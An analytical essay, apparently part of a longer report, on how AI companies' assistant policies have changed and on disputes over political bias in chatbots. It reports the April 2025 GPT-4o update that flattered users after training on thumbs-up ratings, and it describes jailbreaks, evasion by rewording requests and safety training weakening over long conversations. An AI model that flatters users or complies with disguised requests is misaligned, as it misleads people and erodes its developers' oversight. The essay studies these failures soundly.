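Companies revise the policies of their public assistants and replace the models every few months. Dated versions of the written rules, tests repeated on successive models and developers' reports of their own failures show no general loosening. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some rules and tightened others. The best-documented case of a model drifting from its policy involved no attacker.

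### Four explanations for a looser assistant

Suppose an assistant now answers questions that it refused last year. Users may have learned to disguise their requests better. The developer may have trained the model on users' ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. It may also have relaxed a rule because customers wanted it to, or corrected overrefusal, so that the assistant now answers questions its policy always allowed. A tester could separate these explanations fairly well by sending the same requests to last year's version and the current one.

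| Explanation | Written rule | Forbidden requests, asked plainly | Forbidden requests, disguised | Requests always allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Unchanged | Refused as before | Answered more often | No change |
| Training on user ratings | Unchanged | Probably answered more often | Probably answered more often | Answered more often |
| Commercial demand | Looser | Answered more often | Answered more often | Little change |
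| Correction of overrefusal | Unchanged or clearer | Refused as before | Refused as before | Answered more often |

"Forbidden" here means forbidden under the old rule. Real cases are harder to interpret, because a company could also relax its enforcement for commercial reasons without changing the rule, and outsiders would then see much the same pattern as with user ratings.

An announcement also helps show that a change was deliberate, since accidental changes are usually unannounced. A company correcting overrefusal should be able to restate the rule's purpose and explain why the new wording serves it better. The most useful check is whether harm rose afterwards, but companies rarely publish anything that would show this.

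### OpenAI's rule on sexual content

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft, whose six rules included "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content". The February 2025 version still prohibited erotica and extreme gore, but made an exception for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

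The examples show which requests the model could refuse under the new rule. If a user asked for a story about two people having sex on a train, the model could refuse or write a version without explicit detail. Refusing to answer a factual question about how sex works was a violation. The second example looks like a correction of overrefusal, since there's no obvious reason for a ban on erotica to cover a biology lesson.

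OpenAI also cited user demand as a reason to go further, writing that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". It said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while still banning sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company cited "intellectual freedom", outside feedback and its own research as reasons for the whole revision. It had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, though it admitted that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

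OpenAI announced this change and gave its reasons, which is evidence against evasion or an accident. Whether the change eroded the policy depends on what the 2024 rule was for. Each exception weakens the rule if it was meant to keep sexual content out of the product altogether. But if the rule was meant to prevent harm, banning deepfakes while allowing adult fiction more freedom may serve that purpose better.

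The product did not necessarily change when the rule did. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 about allowing erotica for adults, ChatGPT told a user who asked about the plan that it would never allow explicit content. The user complained on OpenAI's forum in a post headed *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. A chatbot is an unreliable source on its maker's plans, so the answer is weak evidence. But if a company loosens a rule without retraining the model, overrefusal rises even though the model behaves as before, because the policy now allows requests that the model still refuses.

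Meanwhile, the rules for teenagers were becoming stricter. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should refuse sexualised or violent role-play with them. In August 2026 it added guidance on which kinds of relationship the model may act out or encourage with teenagers. OpenAI had once described a single ideal behaviour for everybody, but was now dividing its users by age. As with Google's programme for political senders, what the system allows depends partly on who the company thinks the user is. A mistake about someone's age can cause either kind of error, refusing an adult or giving a child adult material.

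### Rules that became stricter, and one that moved both ways

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of its written policy to cover signs of delusions and mania. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that might isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. OpenAI placed this section at the "root" level, the highest of five levels of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

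OpenAI said the revision made longstanding goals more explicit, but legal pressure may also have been a reason for it. In *Update on mental health related work*, OpenAI reported that a court had consolidated several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding in California. Both the February and October 2025 versions of the Model Spec list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their goals. A revision made under the threat of lawsuits would therefore fit the document's stated goals, and it could still be a good revision.

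The largest rewrite came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI dropped most of its rules on style, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because its models were taking more consequential actions and needed good judgment in situations their instructions did not cover.

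In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the overall philosophy similar. OpenAI weakened one rule on paper by moving it from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The rule requires models acting as agents to limit and report the side effects of their actions. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

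In the same revision, OpenAI added a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. The revision therefore makes one protection easier for users to waive, but it also requires more care from the model. A count of loosened and tightened rules would include this revision in both categories and would not show which change mattered more.

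### Requests that the rules let through on purpose

Users can sometimes reword a request and get an answer without the model breaking its policy. In a pair of OpenAI examples from February 2025, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should refuse if the user says they want to build the bomb, but calculate the volume if they only ask for it. OpenAI also told the model never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A bomb-maker who learns this can get the answer by not mentioning the plan to build the bomb.

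In a similar example from 2024, OpenAI said the model should refuse to give tips for shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. The company recognised that a thief could use the shopkeeper's answer, and called this human misuse, which it would handle by acting against the user's account. It took the same view of spam and scams in 2025, because the harm depends on how people use the text after the model writes it.

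This is probably a sensible division of labour, since a shopkeeper and a thief can type the same question. But it makes erosion harder to measure. If more thieves learn to pose as shopkeepers, a test of whether the model follows the Model Spec will give the same score as before, and the change would show up only in account records or in actual theft.

The February 2025 rules also say the model should translate, summarise or correct text that a user provides, even if it would refuse to write that text from scratch, because OpenAI thinks this adds very little risk. To prevent users from exploiting this exception to get new harmful content, the rules tell the model not to fill in missing parts or improve dangerous details.

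### Anthropic's move from rules to reasons

Anthropic has revised both its usage policy and its constitution for Claude. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one of the main problems with the first constitution, published in May 2023, was that Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The version published in January 2026 relies more on explanations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, summarised the change as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though Anthropic kept some absolute bans, such as on helping with biological weapons.

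The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support Anthropic's stated justification, since models that learned reasons behaved better in unfamiliar situations than models that learned only from examples. But outsiders will find erosion harder to detect. Anyone comparing two versions of a policy can see that a company has deleted a prohibition, but they can't see that it has trained the model to weigh an unchanged principle differently, because only the model's behaviour changes.

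Publication dates can also mislead, because a company may train a model on a policy before publishing it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A researcher who tested Claude just before and after the January announcement to measure the new constitution's effect might therefore have compared two models that had both been trained on some version of it. Anthropic also says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

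The usage policy has changed more conventionally. Anthropic announced one revision on 15 August 2025, a month before it took effect. *Usage policy update* (2025) gives the reasons as "user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments, and our enforcement priorities". Those reasons could include customer demand, government pressure and lessons from misuse, so the list doesn't show which of them led to any particular change.

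Pressure to loosen a company's policies doesn't always succeed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can discourage government buyers. The restrictions stayed in place. A history that includes only the rules that changed would exaggerate how often pressure works.

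### Testing successive models

Written rules show what a company intended, but not whether the assistant changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the same 100 sensitive questions, which a model should not answer directly. The share answered fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4 but rose from 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers added a well-known jailbreak, the share fell from 78% to 31% for GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-3.5.

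Two models from the same company had changed in opposite directions over the same three months. GPT-4 became less vulnerable to the jailbreak, whereas evasion alone would have made it more vulnerable. However, a widely known jailbreak is also the easiest kind for a developer to fix. The test can't show whether GPT-4 had also started to refuse more acceptable questions.

The nearest equivalent for 2025 and 2026 is OpenAI's own *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 with the one OpenAI began to release on 3 October. Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The table gives the percentage of answers that met OpenAI's standard, and the estimated fall in substandard answers in real use.

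| Subject | August version | October version | Fall in substandard answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27 | 92 | 65 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77 | 91 | 65 |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50 | 97 | about 80 |

These are large gains in seven weeks, whereas erosion would have produced losses. Part of the gain probably comes from the choice of standard. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, used them to train the new model, and then scored both models by them. The August version had not been trained on some of what the test rewarded. OpenAI faced a similar problem in February 2025, when it reported that its models' adherence to the Model Spec had improved since the previous May but acknowledged that changes in the policy might explain some of the difference.

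In a less circular check, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI published no matching score for harmless conversations, which would have shown whether the model had become too cautious with people who were merely sad. It also warned that future measurements might not be comparable because its methods keep changing, which would make it hard to track erosion over several years.

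Constant monitoring can catch a sudden change in a model's behavior without any new test. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its small model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers, but its automated tools flagged more content as possible violations. The most likely explanation is a side effect of training, since the company had not changed the rule and a wave of new jailbreaks at the same time would have been unlikely. Longer answers might also have given the tools more text to flag, and the brief announcement doesn't rule this out.

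### The update that flattered its users

The clearest case of a model drifting from its policy lasted only a few days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

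In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this probably happened. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the reward signals that grade the model's answers in training. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

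A simple example shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose training scores each answer as

$$(1-w)\,q + w\,r$$

where $q$ is the main quality score, $r$ is the score based on user ratings, and $w$ is the weight on those ratings. An honest answer has $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.4$, because some people dislike it. A flattering answer has $q = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$. If one change sets $w$ at 0.15, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to about 0.65. A second change that had the same effect by itself would look equally safe. But if the two together bring $w$ to 0.30, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or a test that isolates each change.

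The result resembles poisoning because feedback from users pushed the model away from its policy. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, an attacker planted false answers by voting for them, but here the votes were presumably sincere. A developer can look for suspicious accounts to guard against dishonest voters, but that would not have helped here, because the problem was what ordinary people like to hear. Sincere complaints usually improve a spam filter, whereas the thumbs-up button rewarded a fault that the Model Spec already discouraged.

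OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but user approval had helped cause the problem. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used for release decisions measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial with users had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision.

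The evidence suggests that training on user ratings caused the change, since the rule stayed the same, OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance, and the change appeared in ordinary, undisguised conversations. Commercial demand may have contributed, because OpenAI trusted a sign of popularity over its own experts. The change doesn't look like a deliberate correction of overrefusal, because the company reversed it within days and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

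OpenAI has continued to change the assistant in response to user feedback. In March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and said this directly reflected that feedback. The dead ends presumably included some refusals. The change could be a fair correction of overrefusal or a milder form of the GPT-4o problem. To show which, OpenAI would need to publish the model's answers to forbidden and acceptable requests from before and after the change. OpenAI has also had to correct flattery more than once. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 that reduced "overly flattering language" for free users.

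### Why long conversations go wrong more often

A safeguard can also weaken within a single conversation. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during severe crises, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also found that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and it adjusted their thresholds.

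A user in this situation may be desperate and keep talking without trying to get round the policy. A strategic user could exploit the same weakness by drawing out the conversation before asking for what they want.

Long conversations would fail more often even if the safeguards never weakened, because they contain more chances to fail. Suppose the model has a constant 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to each message, independently of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is

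$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

for conversations of 10 and 200 messages. To show that the safeguards themselves weaken, a tester would have to put the same request at the 10th message and at the 200th, and compare the failure rates. OpenAI's wording suggests that it had seen this happen, but it gave no figures.

The problem matters even though such conversations are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. That would be 750,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users the company had reported in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the flattery problem.

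In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected because they were likely to go wrong. The following May, it reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm someone else. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

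OpenAI had also begun to deal with risks that spread over several conversations. A separate model writes short notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later chats, so it is harder to escape notice by opening a new conversation. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the notes raised safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

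OpenAI's graders rated the notes 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some notes probably contained mistakes, which could lead the assistant to treat a harmless user as suspicious. In ordinary chats, the company found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. This is some evidence against a general rise in overrefusal, but an average over ordinary chats could miss a problem for the few people whose notes are wrong.

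## Political disputes over what assistants say and refuse

Nearly everyone accepts that an assistant should refuse to help make a chemical weapon. Political requests are more contentious because a refusal, a caveat or a change of tone can look like taking a side. Since 2025, American officials have accused assistants of left-wing bias, and developers have published tests of how even-handed their models are. The dispute resembles the one over campaign email, but some steps in that dispute have no counterpart in this one.

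### Who may ask for a campaign message

A campaign worker might ask an assistant for a fundraising email warning that the other candidate will cut pensions. This is ordinary political speech that the worker could write in ten minutes. But the assistant could also write thousands of versions, each aimed at the fears of a particular group of voters. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards allowing the single email and forbidding the mass targeting.

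Anthropic's usage policy once prohibited all campaign and lobbying content. In August 2025, the company narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, after hearing that the old rule hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec similarly allowed general political persuasion but not material designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. But OpenAI's usage policies, revised that October, still prohibited political campaigning. The model could therefore follow the Model Spec in writing the pension email while the campaign worker broke OpenAI's terms by using it.

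Anthropic's training goals are also hard to reconcile. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained models since early 2024. One is a refusal to generate rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda", which taken literally would rule out the pension email. Yet Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and its test for political bias includes requests for persuasive essays, which a campaign could paste into an email. Businesses that build products on Claude can set these standards aside as long as they obey the usage policy, so a party's consultants could build an openly partisan tool.

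The people who wanted Anthropic's rule loosened thought it blocked legitimate work. During the 2026 midterms, the more prominent concern was that assistants were too willing to give political advice. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on the eve of the election that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. According to a Pew survey that McQue cites, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them. A voter who asks whom to vote for isn't trying to get around a policy. There seems to have been no comparable public dispute over refused campaign messages.

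Such a fight could start even if an assistant applied one rule to everybody. Suppose it refuses 30% of requests for alarming messages, because they look manipulative, and 5% of requests for calmer ones. One party asks for alarming messages 60% of the time and the other 20% of the time. The refusal rates are then

$$0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 20\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

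The first party could truthfully complain that the assistant refuses it twice as often. The outcomes differ even though the assistant applies the same rule to each party, so critics of the rule would have to argue that it is bad for everyone.

Outsiders can check for unequal treatment more easily with assistants than with email. An auditor can open a new account and send the same request twice, changing only the political party. The North Carolina State researchers couldn't do this with campaign mail, because each sender had a reputation that only the mail service could see.

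### What the developers measured

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics taken from party platforms and cultural arguments. OpenAI wrote the questions on each topic to range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most conservative one is phrased as a complaint about an invasion.

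One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing a political request without a valid reason

OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and more in answers to emotional ones. Answers to strongly liberal questions were less objective than answers to strongly conservative ones. The worst bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

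OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but it gave no rate for political conversations alone. The total includes recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic published its test a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The two requests in each pair came from opposing sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and a pair counted as even-handed if its two answers were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. The table gives percentages, with a dash where Anthropic's text doesn't include the figure.

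| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

These scores, including Llama 4's 66%, don't show whether Republicans or Democrats got the worse answers. Anthropic also tested the Claude models with their usual system prompt, which told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. GPT-5 might therefore have done better in ChatGPT, where the public uses it. Gemini came first even without a system prompt, and Llama 4 came last despite having its own.

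An Anthropic model graded all the models, including Anthropic's own. Because this invites suspicion of bias, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. But most pairs were easy to pass, which makes the 92% less reassuring. If each grader independently passed nine pairs in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

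Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains the graders' largest disagreement, which was over Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The choice of grader matters most in these cases, because polite evasion is a likely form of biased refusal.

Both companies tested mostly American politics. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that Anthropic's test also covered only single questions and answers, so it would not detect an assistant that gradually adopted the user's politics over a long conversation.

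### What Americans thought of the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked the public to judge the political slant of AI models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, comparing anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

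Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI advertises its lack of bias, but its models had the second-strongest perceived slant. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

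Democrats and Republicans agreed, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But the survey measured whether answers sounded partisan, and true statements can sound that way. Hall accepts this and adds that some facts or principles may need to matter more than avoiding perceived slant. Many of the questions, though, had no factual answer. Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged that answer left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less bias and trusted the answers more.

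Grok 4 did well in Anthropic's test, although xAI's earlier models had done badly in the survey. The survey came out in May 2025, before Grok 4, so xAI may have changed its models since. The survey and the test also measure different behaviour. A model can argue equally well for both sides when told which side to take, and still lean left when simply asked whether to keep the death penalty.

| Test | Who chose the questions | Who judged | What counted as neutral |
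|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | Avoiding five faults that OpenAI had found in models' answers |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by other models | Equally good help for both sides |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | The researchers, with some suggestions from respondents | 10,007 Americans | Readers saw no slant |

Older audits mostly gave models political questionnaires. Rozado, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, objects that such questionnaires have biases of their own and force the model to pick from a fixed list of answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, so part of the measured political lean reflects the model's inference about the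 auditor. For example, if a questionnaire seems to come from a left-leaning academic, the model may give answers that such an academic would like.

This would change what the finding means for ordinary users, since a conservative might get more conservative answers than the auditor did. OpenAI's results with emotional questions also suggest that a model's politics depend partly on the user's. No political test fully avoids the problem, because every question gives some hint about who is asking.

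### Where the slant comes from

A model's political slant might come from a developer deliberately training it to favour one side, from the text it learned from, or from the people who rated its answers in training. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), three American digital rights groups, argue against any simple explanation in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They point out that a model fresh from its first stage of training is of little practical use, and that making it useful requires people to decide which answers are better, so there is no neutral original to restore. They quote a 2026 article by Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argue that even a representative group of raters would probably pass on the prevailing norms of their society.

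A developer could narrow down the source of a model's political slant by running the same political test before and after each stage of training. If the slant appeared only after the rating stage, the developer could then read the instructions the raters received. An instruction to prefer progressive answers would be strong evidence of intent. A slant present before any rating would point to the training text. As with the complaint rates of campaign domains, the company holds most of the records that could settle the matter.

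### The executive order and the guidance

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to factual questions to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a partisan email written on request would be acceptable.

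The order covers only what the federal government buys, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. But a vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

Some of the order's examples are better than others. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Those pictures were inaccurate whatever one's politics. The order also counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it calls a destructive ideology. Americans disagree about those concepts, so an instruction to treat them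 as dogma is hardly neutral. Axios similarly noted that the order defines political bias by the government's own positions.

The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was milder. It restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, material for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for details such as what the safety filters restrict and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test uses paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. The memo sets no pass mark and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

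Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that evaluates itself could choose a test that favours its model. If the model argues both sides well but leans to one side when asked for its view, the vendor could submit results from paired prompts and leave out a survey.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the clause's two versions.

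| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals under the company's own policies | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Permitted government use | Any lawful purpose | Purposes set out in the contract |
| Duty to be unbiased | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" it | "Ensure" it |
| DEI named as an example of dogma | Yes | No |
| Surprise tests using the government's own benchmarks | Yes | Yes |

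The GSA's March draft would have exempted the government from much of an assistant's content policy. It appeared the month after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing such an exemption on surveillance and weapons. The GSA dropped the exemption after heavy criticism from industry but made the neutrality duty stricter. The GSA could still keep its benchmarks secret until it used a result against a contractor. Comments on the June draft closed in August 2026.

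### Threats from Missouri and the FTC

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used consumer law to demand internal records on how Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta select or censor inputs. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, several chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last. Bailey called this factually wrong, citing Trump's record on Israel. In his letters to the companies, he also raised the possible loss of a federal legal protection.

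A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is mostly opinion, so it is a poor basis for an accusation of false advertising. A request for one is also difficult for an assistant to answer, because under OpenAI's standard the assistant should neither rank the presidents in its own voice nor refuse without good reason. The safest answer would explain what each president did and leave the ranking to the user.

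Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observed that Republicans had just been accusing these companies of censoring too much, while Bailey's complaint implied that they censored too little. Kazaryan and Haek called the letters "jawboning", or informal government pressure on private speech. Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for jawboning social media companies, and Bailey's announcement cites that lawsuit as proof of his commitment to free speech.

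The FTC took up the argument on 1 July 2026. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its system away from what consumers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, though it might avoid this by describing the model's aims truthfully. The policy would apply to any AI company with American customers, not only federal contractors. Public comment closed on 31 July, and the agency had apparently issued no final version by early December.

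The same proposal objects to pressure from the other political direction. In 2024, Colorado's Democratic-controlled legislature passed an AI law aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC says the law appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological aims. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, replied in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC had wrongly treated any attempt to correct discrimination as ideological bias.

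Each government believed it was correcting a distortion that the other wanted to impose. Correcting a lending model that scores applicants from one district too harshly because of flawed records makes the model more accurate. But if the scores already predict repayment equally well in every district, changing them to equalise approval rates may make the model less accurate. Colorado's law is weaker evidence of pressure on chatbots than Bailey's letters, because the law wasn't mainly about what chatbots say about politics.

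### The case for intervention and the case against

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that without better ways to measure bias, technology executives, whom voters didn't choose and can't remove, are left to decide the ideological direction of their models. A newspaper's readers can all see the same front page, but a chatbot's user sees only one private answer and can't tell whether someone with different politics would have received a better one. Hall thinks competition might produce a healthy range of political views or media controlled by billionaires.

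In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agreed with the FTC that people who rely on an AI system for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it aims materially different from those they would expect. He thought other parts of the proposal departed from established law. He wrote the comment for TechFreedom, which had supported Google in the Gmail lawsuit. His basic point is an ordinary consumer argument that holds for any kind of slant and doesn't require officials to decide which political opinions are correct.

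Opponents of intervention argue that somebody has to define neutrality. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the FTC applying its proposal to newspapers. The agency would decide that a paper had put ideology ahead of accuracy, then make it change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer, which few people would call consumer protection. A later administration could use the same power against models that gave answers it considered wrong on climate or vaccines. The groups also note that the proposal singles out "so-called 'equity'" as an objective that might suppress accuracy, which marks one side of a political argument as suspect.

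They concede that the 2025 order may well be lawful as a rule for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose what it buys. They object on constitutional grounds to extending the same list of disfavoured ideas to the private market. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reported similar complaints from others when the comment period closed.

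I find that neither argument defeats the other.

The companies have a great deal of unaccountable influence, and a federal test of neutrality would move some of it to officials with a direct interest in the assistants' answers. The main overlap between the order and Sayyed's argument is disclosure, which the order accepts as a way to comply and the argument depends on.

### How far the pattern matches campaign email

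In the dispute over campaign email, outsiders measured a disparity, the two sides argued about its cause, officials threatened the company, and the company changed its rules. There is less evidence of these steps in disputes over assistants, especially of companies changing their rules.

| | Campaign email | Assistants | Missing for assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured disparity | Gmail filtered far more Republican than Democratic mail in 2020 | Most models seemed left-leaning to readers, and some helped the two sides unequally | A count of real campaign requests refused, by party |
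| Dispute over cause | Bias, or the senders' own records | Deliberate steering, training text, raters or flawed tests | Developers' records from each stage of training |
| Official threat | The complaint to the election regulator and the FTC letter | Bailey's letters, the procurement terms and the FTC proposal | A known penalty for political bias |
| Rule change | Google's programmes for political senders | Anthropic's narrower ban on campaign content | Evidence that a threat caused it |

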